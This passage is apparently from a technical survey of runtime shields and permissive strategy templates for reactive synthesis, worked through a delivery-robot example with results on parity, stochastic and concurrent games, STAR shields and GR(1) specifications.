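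Assuming worst-case behaviour from the controller can also be too pessimistic. In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) treat the controller as random and estimate its behaviour from observations. Their method updates the model's probabilities and computes a new shield at regular intervals. Only the shield still makes choices, so the game becomes an MDP, which is easier to solve. In their traffic example, an accident on a highway sends cars onto smaller roads, and the adaptive shield keeps traffic moving where it would jam under the unshielded controller.

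The shield should interfere at different times if the controller is modelled as random. With λ = 0.4 and a delivery robot that chooses uniformly between its two options at Depot and in Hall, the average cost per step is 0.514 if the shield never interferes, 0.533 if it replaces both "wait" and "back", and 0.500 if it replaces only "back". The best shield therefore lets the robot wait at Depot but stops it from turning back in Hall, one step from Goal.

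| Weight λ | Robot that always stalls | Robot that chooses at random |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.29 | replace "wait" and "back" | replace "wait" and "back" |
| 0.29 to 0.33 | replace "wait" and "back" | replace "back" |
| 0.33 to 0.46 | never interfere | replace "back" |
| above 0.46 | never interfere | never interfere |

Better estimates don't necessarily restore progress. If the robot starts to stall at every opportunity and the model learns this correctly, the optimal shield at λ = 0.4 stops interfering, because each delivery now requires two replacements. The designer has to lower λ and compute the shield again. Anand and colleagues address this rigidity with a parameter that an operator can change at runtime. Alternatively, a deadline shield placed after the quantitative one would guarantee deliveries at any λ, and would override the quantitative shield only at the last moment.

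## How can "eventually" be turned into local rules?

A deadline shield can't force deliveries until someone picks a number of steps, but a strategy template doesn't need this number. A template is a short list of rules about individual actions, and every strategy that obeys all the rules wins. In 2023, Anand and colleagues showed how to compute templates for parity games, and therefore for every ω-regular objective. The delivery robot's template lets it wait at Depot any finite number of times before each delivery.

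### Three kinds of rule

The rules apply to edges. For the robot, an edge is a pair of a state and an action, such as Depot–go. A template consists of a set S of unsafe edges, a set D of co-live edges, and a collection of live groups, each of which is a set of edges. An infinite run obeys the template if three conditions hold:

- For every edge e in S, G ¬e. The run never takes an unsafe edge.
- For every edge e in D, F G ¬e. The run takes a co-live edge only finitely often.
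- For every live group H, if G F src(H), then G F H, where src(H) is the set of states in which the edges of H start. If the run visits these states infinitely often, it also takes edges of H infinitely often.

A strategy follows the template if all its runs obey it. The template is winning if every strategy that follows it wins from every state in the winning region.

A live group can contain edges from several states, and the run only has to keep using at least one of them. Suppose the robot's building had two halls, each with its own door to Goal. If one live group contained both doors, the robot could use the same door every time. If each door were in its own group, a robot that kept visiting both halls would have to keep using both doors.

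Co-live edges and live groups restrict the infinite run rather than any particular step, so even after a million waits, the robot can wait once more without violating the template. A template can therefore cover all the strategies θₖ, which let the robot wait up to k times before each delivery, although no single winning multi-strategy can include them all. For the same reason, a template alone cannot serve as a shield, which must decide at runtime when the robot has waited long enough.

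### A template for repeated deliveries

For a Büchi objective, the algorithm first computes the winning region W, then works backwards from the target, much like the attractor computation. The version below builds each live group only from states that are new in that round.

1. Mark as unsafe every edge that starts in W and may lead out of W, and delete it.
2. Let I be the set of target states in W.
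3. Let A be I together with every state from which the remaining edges lead into I sooner or later, whatever the agent and the environment do.
4. Let B be the set of states outside A that have an edge certain to lead into A. Put all these edges into one new live group.
5. Replace I with A ∪ B. If I is not yet all of W, go back to step 3.

For the delivery robot, W is Depot, Hall and Goal, so the unsafe edges are Hall–enter and Hall–ledge. I starts as Goal alone. Step 3 adds nothing, because the robot can still turn back in Hall. Step 4 creates the live group {Hall–ahead}, because Hall has an edge to Goal. In the second round, I contains Goal and Hall. Step 3 again adds nothing, because the robot can wait at Depot, and step 4 creates the live group {Depot–go}. I now equals W, so the algorithm stops.

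| Edge | Rule |
|---|---|
| Hall–enter, Hall–ledge | never take |
| Hall–ahead | take infinitely often if Hall recurs forever |
| Depot–go | take infinitely often if Depot recurs forever |
| Depot–wait, Hall–back, Goal–return | no rule |

A robot that waits once before its first delivery, twice before its second, and so on follows this template. A shield with a fixed limit on waiting would eventually block the robot.

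To see why following the template is enough, number each state by the round in which it joined I, with 0 for the targets. A run that follows the template never leaves W. Let m be the lowest number among the states the run visits infinitely often, and suppose m is greater than 0. If a state numbered m joined in step 3, every continuation from it reaches a lower-numbered state. If it joined in step 4, the live group of round m requires the run to take an edge into A infinitely often, and from A the run again reaches a lower-numbered state. There are only finitely many states, so the run visits some lower-numbered state infinitely often, which contradicts the choice of m. So m is 0, and the run visits a target infinitely often.

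The argument resembles the one for fair agents, but a live group only requires the agent to repeat the edges that bring it closer to the target, not every allowed action.

To get one concrete strategy, a designer can delete the unsafe and co-live edges and have the agent alternate between the remaining edges in each state. The robot would wait, go to Hall, turn back, wait, go to Hall again, go ahead to Goal and return, making one delivery every seven steps.

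### Co-live edges and parking

Live groups can make the robot return to Depot again and again, but they can't make it stop leaving. For a task of the form "eventually always p", such as parking at Depot for good, the algorithm uses co-live edges:

1. Compute W and delete the unsafe edges, as before.
2. Find the core, the set of states from which the agent can keep p true forever. Mark every edge that may lead out of the core as co-live.
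3. Add states in layers. A state joins when it has an edge that is certain to lead into the set built so far, and its other edges become co-live.
4. If some states of W are left over, remove the set and repeat steps 2 and 3 on the rest. From these states, the environment can keep the agent out of the first core only by letting it settle somewhere else where p holds.

For the parking task, the core is Depot, so Depot–go is co-live. Hall and Goal are both added in the first layer, Hall through "back" and Goal through "return". Hall–ahead is also co-live because it leads to Goal, which is in the same layer as Hall. The robot may make any finite number of trips before it parks.

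The rule for Hall–ahead is redundant, since the robot can't take "ahead" infinitely often without also taking "go" infinitely often. Phalakarn and colleagues give a similar example of templates that differ in size but describe the same runs. With the extra rule, a designer who extracts a strategy by deleting all co-live edges would remove "ahead" unnecessarily. Phalakarn and colleagues also suggest that smaller templates may cause fewer conflicts when a designer combines them.

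### Combining the rules for parity objectives

The parity algorithm follows McNaughton and Zielonka's recursion and records rules along the way. Let d be the highest priority in the game.

If d is even and the agent wins everywhere outside the attractor of the states with priority d, the algorithm adds live groups that lead from everywhere in the attractor to the priority-d states. A run that follows the template then either visits those states infinitely often or eventually stays outside the attractor, where the agent wins by following the template from the recursive call.

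If d is odd, the agent must eventually stop seeing it. The algorithm sets aside the states from which the environment can force a visit to d and solves the remaining game. U is the set of states from which the agent wins that game. The algorithm marks every edge by which the agent could leave U as co-live and adds live groups that lead into U from its attractor. A run that visits U infinitely often must then eventually stay there, where the agent never sees d again and wins by following U's own template. The algorithm treats the states outside the attractor of U in the same way. Anand and colleagues use this reasoning in a proof by induction on the number of states.

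The worst-case running time is the same as for computing a single winning strategy with Zielonka's algorithm.

### Winning strategies that break the template

Every strategy that follows the template wins, but some winning strategies don't follow it. Anand and colleagues show this with a game on three states, a, b and d, where the agent must visit d infinitely often. From a, the agent can move to d or b. From b, the environment moves to a or d. From d, the agent returns to a. The algorithm produces the live group {a–d}.

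An agent can also win by always trying b first and moving straight to d if the environment sends it back to a, because it visits d in every round either way. But if the environment always moves from b to d, the run is a, b, d, a, b, d and so on. This run visits a infinitely often and never takes the edge from a to d, so it breaks the rule. The strategy needs memory, because in a the agent must know whether it has just come from b or from d.

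The omissions can be larger for parity objectives. Suppose the robot must either keep delivering or park at Depot. This objective gives Depot priority 0, Goal priority 2 and every other state priority 1. The robot can force a visit to Goal from every state in W, so the algorithm returns the same two live groups as for repeated deliveries, and the template leaves out parking.

According to Anand and colleagues, an earlier method by Klein, Baier and Klüppelholz captures all winning strategies. Its templates are more complicated and take more computation, and they lose many of the joint solutions when a designer combines several objectives.

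### Combining several tasks

To combine two tasks on the same map, the designer takes all the rules from both templates. If some strategy follows the combined rules, it wins both games. The rules may conflict, however, in either of two ways:

- every edge of some state is unsafe or co-live;
- a state is the source of a live group, but all the edges of that group that start there are unsafe or co-live.

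Templates for a single task never contain conflicts. If a combination of templates does, the algorithm gives the conflicted states the highest odd priority in every task, which requires the agent to eventually stop visiting them. It then recomputes the templates on the states from which the agent can win each task separately, and repeats this until no conflict remains.

For example, suppose an operator adds the task "eventually stop visiting Goal" for the robot that must either keep delivering or park at Depot. The new task's template makes Hall–ahead co-live, but the old template puts it in a live group, so the two conflict in Hall. The algorithm therefore requires the robot to eventually stop visiting Hall. The new templates make Depot–go co-live and no longer conflict. The robot must now eventually park at Depot, which satisfies both tasks.

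The method can also fail when a solution exists. If the operator instead adds "eventually stop visiting Hall", Depot–go is both live and co-live, and the conflict is at Depot. The algorithm then requires the robot to eventually stop visiting Depot. This is impossible because every infinite run that stays in W keeps returning there, so the algorithm reports that the robot cannot win from any state. Waiting at Depot forever would satisfy both tasks, but the algorithm misses this solution because the first template left out parking. Anand and colleagues give a similar example. A polynomial-time algorithm that finds every solution is unlikely to exist, because deciding whether an agent can satisfy even two parity objectives together is coNP-complete.

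Templates with numerical objectives are harder to combine. *Quantitative Strategy Templates* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes templates that allow an edge only if the agent has enough energy left to take it and still win. These templates capture every winning strategy for a single energy objective. The paper also covers objectives that set a minimum for a long-run average reward. Meeting several of these at once may require infinite memory, so the method then produces a single strategy instead of a combined template.

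### Losing an action

A motor may fail or a door may jam while the robot is running. If this makes some edges permanently unavailable, the software marks them as unsafe and checks for conflicts. If there are none, it can extract a new strategy in time proportional to the number of edges. Otherwise it removes the unavailable edges from the map and computes a new template. This procedure finds a winning strategy whenever one still exists.

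Suppose Hall had a second door to Goal, and the live group contained both. If one door jammed permanently, the robot could use the other without any new computation. On the original map, losing "ahead" causes a conflict in Hall, and the new computation correctly shows that deliveries are no longer possible.

Some faults make an edge unavailable only some of the time. If the robot can see which actions are available, it takes live edges whenever it can and other permitted edges in the meantime. Anand and colleagues prove that this strategy wins under two conditions. First, if the agent keeps returning to the source of an unreliable edge, that edge must be available on infinitely many of those visits. Second, every state in which the agent chooses must have a reliable edge that is neither unsafe nor co-live. The robot can therefore tolerate an unreliable "ahead", because it can go back to Depot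 and try again later, but not an unreliable "return", because that is the only edge out of Goal.

### Experiments with parity games

Anand and colleagues implemented the algorithms in a tool called PeSTel and compared it with GenZiel, a solver that always finds the complete winning region for several parity objectives. They adapted games from SYNTCOMP, an annual competition for synthesis tools. They split the objectives of 200 games into several parity objectives (set A) and added random objectives to more than 1,400 games (set B). Each tool had ten seconds per game.

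| Test | PeSTel, average | GenZiel, average | Games where PeSTel was faster | PeSTel timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A, all objectives at once | 343 ms | 64 ms | 74% | 0 |
| Set B, all objectives at once | 60 ms | 47 ms | 93% | 1 |
| Set B, one objective at a time | 91 ms | 208 ms | 97% | 2 |

PeSTel has the higher average time in the first two tests because it is slow on games that the agent cannot win. GenZiel recognises these quickly, while PeSTel must first work through most of the objectives. When objectives arrive one at a time, GenZiel must solve the whole game again for each new one, whereas PeSTel reuses the templates it already has.

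Although the method is incomplete, PeSTel never returned less than the full winning region. This is good evidence that the failure described above is uncommon in such games, but random objectives may not conflict in the same way as requirements engineers write for one machine.

The fault tests made randomly chosen edges unavailable in over 200 games. Most games had no conflict even when 30% of their edges were faulty, and the conflicts that occurred affected only a few states. A small map with a single route to the goal, like the robot's, is much more vulnerable to faults.

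### Random outcomes

In 2024, Phalakarn and colleagues extended templates to stochastic games, which have random moves as well as an opponent. Their templates use the same three kinds of rule but guarantee success with probability one instead of on every run. For parity objectives, they first remove the randomness with Chatterjee and colleagues' reduction, then compute a template and drop any rules about positions the reduction added.

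Even with the sticking door, a robot that takes "ahead" infinitely often reaches Goal infinitely often with probability one. The template for repeated deliveries on the original map is therefore almost surely winning here too.

Phalakarn and colleagues also propose a more permissive way to extract a strategy, which keeps co-live edges instead of deleting them. The agent picks edges at random according to their weights. Each time it takes a co-live edge, it multiplies that edge's weight by a factor α below 1. It can also increase the weight of a live edge after using it. They conclude that the agent takes a co-live edge infinitely often with probability zero.

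This doesn't hold for the parking robot. If "wait" and "go" start with weight 1 and α is 1/2, then after k trips the robot leaves Depot with probability 1/(2ᵏ + 1) at each step it spends there. This probability stays the same until the robot leaves again, so with probability one it eventually does, and the trips become rarer but never stop. Reducing the weight at every visit to Depot, whether or not the robot takes "go", would fix the problem because the probabilities of leaving would then have a finite sum.

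### When both players move at once

In all the games so far, the environment sees the agent's action before responding. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which both players choose at the same time. In its example, two robots move around a ring of cells, each going clockwise or anticlockwise, and one of them has to enter a green cell alone. If that robot picks its direction by a fixed rule, the other can always stop it, so it has to randomise, which lets it succeed with probability one.

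Since the agent randomises, the rules must restrict probabilities:

- The agent gives unsafe actions probability zero.
- For co-live actions, the probabilities that the agent gives them over all its visits to a state must have a finite sum.
- For live actions, the agent must be ready for every move of the opponent. For each such move, some set of the agent's actions would bring it closer to the target. At each visit, take the probability of the set that the agent is least likely to choose from. If the agent keeps visiting states in the same layer, these probabilities must have an infinite sum.

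A live action needs more than a positive probability at each visit. If the agent chooses it with probability 1/2 on the first visit, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, the probabilities sum to 1, and the agent has about a 29% chance of never choosing it. If the probabilities are instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum is infinite, and the agent chooses the action infinitely often with probability one.

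"Eventually always" tasks also become harder in concurrent games. In a turn-based game, unsafe and co-live edges are enough, because the algorithm can mark every edge that makes no progress as co-live. In a concurrent game, whether an action makes progress can depend on the opponent's move, so the template also needs live groups to bring the agent to the core. The method covers safety, Büchi and "eventually always" objectives but not parity objectives in general, and its templates leave out some winning strategies.

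To test how well concurrent templates combine, Anand and colleagues added random objectives to four games of 26 to 55 states. When they added one Büchi objective to another, the share of samples with a conflict varied with the new objective's number of target states, but was never above 36%. Conflicts were more common when they added more objectives or used "eventually always" tasks. Unlike the 2023 algorithm, the concurrent method has no procedure for resolving conflicts, so the designer gets no combined template when one occurs.

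They also used a template to adapt a strategy at runtime. In the ring example, a robot that chose each direction with equal probability needed about three steps on average to enter a green cell alone. A second version observed the other robot's moves and shifted its probabilities towards the direction more likely to succeed, while still following the template. This version needed noticeably fewer steps against some opponents in 10,000 simulated runs per setting.

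## How does a template-based shield intervene, and what does it cost in reward?

A strategy template lets the delivery robot wait at Depot any finite number of times, so it doesn't specify when a shield should intervene. Anand and colleagues address this with shields called STARs (Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields), which they presented at the AAMAS 2026 conference. A STAR adjusts the action probabilities of an already trained policy just before the agent samples its next action. The longer the agent goes without taking an action that leads towards its goal, the more likely the STAR makes that action.

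### The update rule

The shield keeps a counter c for each co-live edge and each live group in the template. For a co-live edge, c counts the times the agent has taken that edge. For a live group, c counts the times the agent has acted in one of the group's source states since it last took an edge from the group.

Two parameters control the shield: the enforcement parameter γ (unrelated to the discount factor, which shares its symbol) and the threshold θ. Suppose the policy gives action a the probability p(a) in the current state. The shield computes the new probabilities in three steps:

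1. Give each action a weight. The weight is 0 if the action is unsafe, p(a) − γc if it is co-live, p(a) + γc if it belongs to a live group, and p(a) if the template has no rule about it.
2. Replace negative weights with 0, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Remove every action whose share is θ or less, and rescale the rest again.

The threshold has to be smaller than 1 divided by the number of actions, because otherwise step 3 could remove all of them.

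In the template for repeated deliveries, Depot–go is in a live group. Suppose the robot's policy picks "wait" at Depot with probability 0.9 and "go" with probability 0.1. After k waits in a row, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 + γk, so the share of "wait" is 0.9/(1 + γk). With θ = 0.05, the shield removes "wait" once γk reaches 17, after 85 waits at γ = 0.2 or 17 waits at γ = 1.

| Waits since the last "go" | Probability of "wait", γ = 0.2 | Probability of "wait", γ = 1 |
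|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 17 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 85 | 0 | 0 |

Once the robot takes "go", the counter returns to zero and the robot's original probabilities apply again. The robot hardly ever reaches the cut-off. At γ = 1, the probability of 17 waits in a row is below one in a trillion.

The template sets no limit on waiting, but any fixed γ and θ do. Under any policy, the actions outside the live group have a combined share of at most 1/(1 + γk) after k visits, so the shield has removed them by the time k reaches (1/θ − 1)/γ. For θ = 0.05 and γ = 1, that is 19 visits, so the robot can wait at most 19 times in a row at Depot and turn back at most 19 times in Hall before each delivery. Getting from Depot to Goal then takes at most 20 × 21 = 420 steps, compared with 9,312 at γ = 0.2. A longer route to the goal has more live groups, and at γ = 1 each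 additional group multiplies the worst case by about 20.

The threshold can also delay progress. If the policy picked "go" with probability 0.01 and γ were 0.01, the share of "go" would start below θ, and the shield would remove "go" until the robot had waited five times. A designer who chooses a low γ may therefore also need a lower θ.

Co-live edges work in the opposite direction. In the parking task, where the robot must eventually stay at Depot for good, "go" is co-live. At γ = 0.2, one trip lowers the weight of "go" from 0.1 to −0.1, and the robot never leaves Depot again. At γ = 0.01, it can make up to six trips. The probability of "go" reaches exactly zero because the shield subtracts a fixed amount for each trip instead of multiplying the weight by a constant factor.

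### Changing the shield while it runs

An operator can change γ at any time. For example, raising γ after an alarm would send the robot to a safe zone sooner, and lowering it would let the robot go back to collecting reward. If new tasks arrive at runtime, the software combines their templates with the existing one. The guarantees carry over if the templates have no unresolved conflict and the agent is in the combined winning region at that moment.

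Anand and colleagues argue that this condition usually holds for robots, because most can retrace their steps and so reach every relevant position from every safe one. The delivery robot is an exception, because no shield can help if an operator asks for deliveries after it has parked in Room.

### Guarantees on the task and on interference

The correctness theorem assumes that γ and θ are positive, the agent starts in the winning region, the template is winning, and the policy gives every action a positive probability. Under these conditions, every run of the shielded policy follows the template. The shield gives unsafe actions probability zero, removes each co-live action after a bounded number of uses, and eventually removes every alternative to a neglected live group. The agent therefore meets its objective surely or almost surely, depending on the kind of template the designer computed.

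The last condition rules out a policy that puts all its probability on an unsafe action, because the shield would then have nothing to rescale. A designer can meet this condition by first adding a small amount to the probability of every action.

Even without the threshold, the robot would deliver with probability one, because each wait makes another less likely. Step 3 guarantees delivery in every possible run.

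Minimal interference is harder to guarantee for a liveness shield. Cano and colleagues note that a maximally permissive winning strategy would give a minimally interfering shield, but the delivery task has no such strategy. Anand and colleagues therefore prove two weaker results.

The first compares finite histories. For any length l and tolerance ε, there are values of γ and θ for which every history of length l that could still lead to success has a probability under the shielded policy greater than its original probability minus ε. For the robot, the history of ten waits in a row has probability 0.349 without a shield, 0.225 at γ = 0.01 and 0.333 at γ = 0.001. The right γ depends on both l and ε.

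The second result is that if the template contains only live groups, suitable parameters can keep the expected average cost of interference over an infinite run below any chosen ε. The cost at each step is the total variation distance between the original and shielded action probabilities, multiplied by a bounded weight that may depend on the history. At Depot with γ = 0.2, this distance is 0 on the first decision, 0.15 after one wait and 0.45 after five.

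This condition is necessary because a lower γ does not reduce the reward lost to unsafe actions. If the robot's policy picks "enter" half the time in Hall, the shield has to remove that half of the probability on every visit. Likewise, a policy that keeps picking a co-live action will conflict with the shield forever. The template for the robot's full map contains unsafe edges, so the result doesn't apply there directly. A designer can fix this by training the robot behind a pre-shield that blocks "enter" and "ledge". On the remaining three states, the template consists of two live groups.

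### Discounted reward

If the winning region contains every state, then for any ε > 0 there are parameters that keep the shielded policy's discounted reward within ε of the original policy's. Anand and colleagues derive this from the result on histories, using the fact that the beginning of a run mostly determines its discounted reward.

Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for each wait, perhaps for sorting parcels, and the discount factor is 0.9. Waiting forever earns a total discounted reward of 10. Only about 0.0003 of that comes after the first 100 steps, so a robot that waits 100 times and then delivers without pause forever loses almost nothing. Anand and colleagues note that an operator can exploit this by starting with a low γ and raising it later. The small loss probably reflects a weakness of discounted reward as a measure more than a strength of the shield, since discounting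 hides nearly all the reward lost to deliveries.

### Average reward

The long-run average counts the reward lost on every delivery in full. The robot earns nothing during the three moves of a round trip, so if it waits n times per trip, it earns an average of n/(n + 3) per step. That average is 0.9 with 27 waits and 0.99 with 297. A robot that never leaves Depot averages 1, which no fixed n can reach.

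*Measuring and Synthesizing Systems in Probabilistic Environments* (2010) generalizes this schedule to a finite-memory strategy that alternates between two stages and comes within 2ε of the best possible average. The paper also proves that if a deterministic strategy with finite memory reaches the best average exactly, so does one without memory. At Depot, a deterministic robot without memory either always waits and never delivers, or never waits and earns nothing. So no deterministic strategy with finite memory can average 1 and still keep delivering forever.

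A robot with unlimited memory can keep making deliveries without lowering its long-run average reward if it waits longer before each delivery than before the last, so that the trips take up a vanishing share of its time. Dantam and Mayr (2026), in *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*, describe the same effect with a reward of −1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which still gives a long-run average of zero. They also show that an agent in an MDP that may randomise needs no memory to stay strictly above a lower average. For example, a robot that waits with probability 27/28 at each step earns 0.9 on average.

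The next table gives the exact trade-off for the policy that waits with probability 0.9, assuming the robot always goes ahead in Hall. Interference is the average total variation distance per step.

| γ | Mean waits per delivery | Mean steps per delivery | Average reward | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no shield | 9.0 | 12.0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 6.1 | 9.1 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
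| 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

As γ falls towards zero, the reward approaches 0.75, which is what this policy earns without a shield. The shield stays close to the policy it receives, so the shielded policy is close to optimal only if the original policy was.

### Why the agent must be able to return

For the average reward, Anand and colleagues also require the MDP to be a good end component. *Minimizing Expected Cost Under Hard Boolean Constraints, with Applications to Quantitative Synthesis* (Almagor, Kupferman and Velner, 2016) defines an end component as a set of states in which the agent can stay forever, whatever the random outcomes, and within which it can travel from any state to any other with positive probability. The component is good if its highest priority is even. Depot, Hall and Goal together form a good end component, because Goal has priority 2 and the robot can always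 return to Depot.

Chatterjee and Doyen (2011), in *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes*, recall a standard lemma that, under any strategy, the states an agent visits infinitely often form an end component with probability one. The long-run average therefore depends only on the end component where the agent ends up.

Suppose a gate locks behind the robot when it first leaves Depot, "back" no longer works, and "return" leads from Goal to Hall. The robot can still deliver forever from each of the three states, so the winning region is the same. But once it leaves Depot, it can never go back to earn more reward. If it waits forever, it averages 1, and if it leaves, however late, it averages 0. No choice of γ gives it both deliveries and a high average. On the original map, the robot can make up for the reward it loses on each trip by waiting longer at Depot afterwards.

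Alternating between reward and task can also fail when the agent must succeed on every possible run. In an example by Almagor and colleagues, an agent loses 1 unit of reward per step for staying put. To meet its parity objective, it can keep making attempts that each succeed with probability 1/2, or it can take an exit and lose 10 units per step forever. An agent with finite memory must take the exit after a bounded number of failures in a row. Such a streak eventually happens with probability one, so the average loss is 10 per step. An agent with unlimited memory can tolerate longer and longer streaks, and its average loss can come as close to 1 as desired.

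Anand and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on average reward limits the shield's benefit. In a good end component, a policy that gives every action a positive probability already meets the objective with probability one, for the same reason that a fair agent reaches its goal, so the shield only makes the visits more frequent.

A further theorem therefore covers frequency. For an objective that the agent can surely meet, and any frequency up to 1 divided by the number of states, some γ and θ make every run visit the even-priority states at least that often. For the robot's three states, the limit is one delivery every three steps. Reaching that limit seems to require a counter that includes the current visit. If the counter is still zero when the robot arrives in a state, the robot can wait once at Depot and turn back once in Hall, however large γ is. The slowest such run makes one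 delivery every seven steps. When success is only almost sure, the theorem doesn't apply, and the achievable frequency also depends on the transition probabilities.

### FactoryBot

Anand and colleagues tested the trade-off on 383 random grid worlds, which they call FactoryBot. The grids had sides of 5 to 13 cells and contained walls, a region with positive rewards and a goal region. The robot's original policy maximised average reward and ignored the goal. For each grid and each value of γ, they ran the shielded robot for 100,000 steps from a random starting position and recorded its average reward and its visits to the goal region.

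The two regions were 0.1 to 0.2 grid side lengths apart in 194 "close" grids and 0.7 to 0.9 side lengths apart in 189 "far" grids. Raising γ increased goal visits and reduced reward in both groups, and both effects were steeper in the far grids.

Replacing the 3 in n/(n + 3) with the length of the round trip shows why distance matters. In 10-by-10 grids, a round trip without detours takes 2 to 4 steps in a close grid and 14 to 18 in a far one. If the robot earns nothing on the way, it can make one visit every 20 to 40 steps in the close grid and still keep 90% of the reward, but only one every 140 to 180 steps in the far grid. To lose the same share of reward in both, an operator has to choose a lower γ for the far grid.

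The experiment also tested a simpler method, adding random noise to the policy. The noise makes the robot wander around the grid and reach the goal region by accident, so it loses reward on many steps that bring it no closer. A STAR raises the probability only of actions that lead towards the goal. For the same loss of reward, the robots with STARs visited the goal region much more often. Adding more noise never raised the frequency of visits above a very low level, whereas a higher γ could make visits very frequent but reduced reward.

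The delivery robot's map is too small to show this difference. At Depot the only alternative to waiting is "go", so noise and a STAR both make the robot more likely to choose it.

In a second benchmark, Overcooked-AI, two agents cook soups together in a simulated kitchen. The shield had to make them keep producing soups from an additional recipe. Anand and colleagues expect the same trade-off there, but on this benchmark they measured the shield's computation time, not the agents' behavior.

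### LunarLander

The third test used LunarLander, a standard benchmark in which an agent fires thrusters to land a spacecraft safely. Anand and colleagues made the environment taller, placed the landing pad at random and removed the reward for landing on it. They then trained a policy with the PPO algorithm for 50,000 steps, and it learned to land safely, though not necessarily on the pad.

The lander's state has eight continuous dimensions, including its position and velocity. The shield's model covers only the horizontal and vertical position, on a 60-by-60 grid, and assumes that each action moves the lander by exactly one cell. But a lander keeps drifting after its engine stops, so the correctness theorem doesn't apply, and there is no proof that the shielded lander will reach the pad.

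For comparison, they built a safety shield that stops the lander from leaving the area or landing off the pad. They ran each version with 200 random seeds.

| Setting | Landed on the pad | Average steps to land on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety shield | 31% | 8,082 |
| STAR | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield tripled the success rate, but successful landings took longer than without a shield. It blocked landings away from the pad but did not steer the lander towards it. The STAR steered the lander to the pad, and it arrived more often and sooner. The averages include only successful landings, so each row covers a different set of runs.

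This is good evidence that a liveness shield can help even with a crude model. However, the 87% success rate required a well-chosen γ, which a designer would need trial runs to find. The missing proof also matters, because 13% of runs failed, whereas a shield computed from a correct model would have brought the lander to the pad in every run that started in the winning region, given enough time.

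### Limits

A STAR acts only after training, so an operator can add a task without retraining the policy, which can save a lot of computation. But the policy never learns to do the task efficiently. In a FactoryBot grid, the original policy steers the robot back to the reward region from every cell, and the shield has to counteract this at each stage of the route. An agent trained on both the reward and the task could go straight to the goal and back. Anand and colleagues note that methods that apply the specification during training can reach optimal rewards more easily.

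The shield also needs the probability that the policy gives each action and the transition graph, which lists the states that each action may lead to. Anand and colleagues leave unknown graphs to future work. The shield doesn't need the transition probabilities, the rewards or access to how the policy works internally. Because it has no access to rewards, it can't steer the agent towards the most rewarding of several good end components.

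Finally, the experiments don't compare STARs with their closest predecessor, the quantitative shields of 2019, because the software for those shields wasn't publicly available. Random noise is a weak baseline because it doesn't use the map. A quantitative shield can also force progress, with a chosen penalty for intervening, and the two approaches might perform similarly on a fixed task where γ doesn't need to change at runtime. Anand and colleagues have published their code, which covers all three benchmarks.

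## What if the environment can block the goal forever?

Suppose a door separates Hall from Goal. At each step the environment opens or shuts the door, and the delivery robot sees whether it is open before moving. "Ahead" leads to Goal if the door is open and leaves the robot in Hall if it is shut. The environment can prevent every delivery by keeping the door shut.

For this map, the Büchi algorithm returns an empty winning region. It removes Hall and Depot in the first round because "ahead" may fail, then Goal in the second because "return" leads to Depot. The task is unrealizable, meaning no strategy can satisfy it against every possible environment. A safety shield can still keep the robot out of Crash, but no shield can guarantee deliveries, because a shield controls only the robot.

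Designers usually respond by adding an assumption about the environment. Here, assuming that the door is open infinitely often is enough. The robot can then go to Hall, try "ahead" until the door opens, deliver, and start again.

### GR(1) specifications

Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, work with specifications of this kind. Their fragment of LTL, GR(1), is short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1. Its core is an implication from m assumptions to n goals:

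(G F p₁ ∧ … ∧ G F pₘ) → (G F q₁ ∧ … ∧ G F qₙ).

A full specification also gives starting conditions and step-by-step rules for both sides. The robot's goal formula is G F open → G F Goal, and its rules are the map and the ban on Crash.

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) points out that if a specification is a plain implication from assumptions to guarantees, the system has no obligations when the environment breaks an assumption. Bloem and colleagues use a stricter reading, in which the system must obey its own step-by-step rules for as long as the environment has obeyed its rules. If the door never opens, the robot doesn't have to deliver, but it still must not crash.

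To find the winning region, write Cpre(S) for the states from which the robot can make sure that the next state is in S, whatever the environment does with the door. For one assumption and one goal, the region is

νZ. μY. νX. (Goal ∧ Cpre(Z)) ∨ Cpre(Y) ∨ (¬open ∧ Cpre(X)).

The symbol ν marks a set that starts with every state and shrinks, and μ marks a set that starts empty and grows. Each layer has its own job:

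- **X, the waiting layer.** From a state in X, the robot can wait for as long as the door stays shut. If the wait ends, it is at Goal or can move into Y. If the wait never ends, the assumption is false.
- **Y, the progress layer.** Each round of Y adds states that are one stage further from Goal, so the robot needs only finitely many stages to get there.
- **Z, the repetition layer.** Z keeps only the states from which the robot can reach Goal and then start again.

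Each state of this game combines a location with the door's latest position. The first round of Y contains Goal and "Hall, shut". From "Hall, shut" the robot tries "ahead", which leaves it in place while the door is shut and takes it to Goal once the door opens. The next two rounds add "Hall, open" and both Depot states. Room is never added, because the environment can keep opening the door while the robot is locked in Room. The winning region is again Depot, Hall and Goal. Without an assumption, the third term disappears and the formula reduces to the Büchi algorithm.

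With n goals, the formula has one copy of Z per goal, and the robot moves on to the next goal after reaching one. With m assumptions, the robot may wait for any one of them to be met. The number of set operations is proportional to mnN², where N is the number of states, while synthesis for full LTL takes doubly exponential time.

### A fair robot can miss every opening

A shield can keep the robot in this region, as before, but a fair agent behind it may never deliver. Suppose the environment opens the door only when the robot is at Depot. A robot that picks its actions at random keeps going back to Depot, so the door is open infinitely often and the assumption holds. Yet the door is shut whenever the robot is in Hall.

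The earlier theorem about fair agents doesn't apply because G F open → G F Goal is not upward-closed. A run wins if the door is open only finitely often, but adding infinitely many visits to states with an open door can make it lose. To guarantee deliveries, a shield would at some point have to hold the robot in Hall until the door opens.

### Counter-strategies

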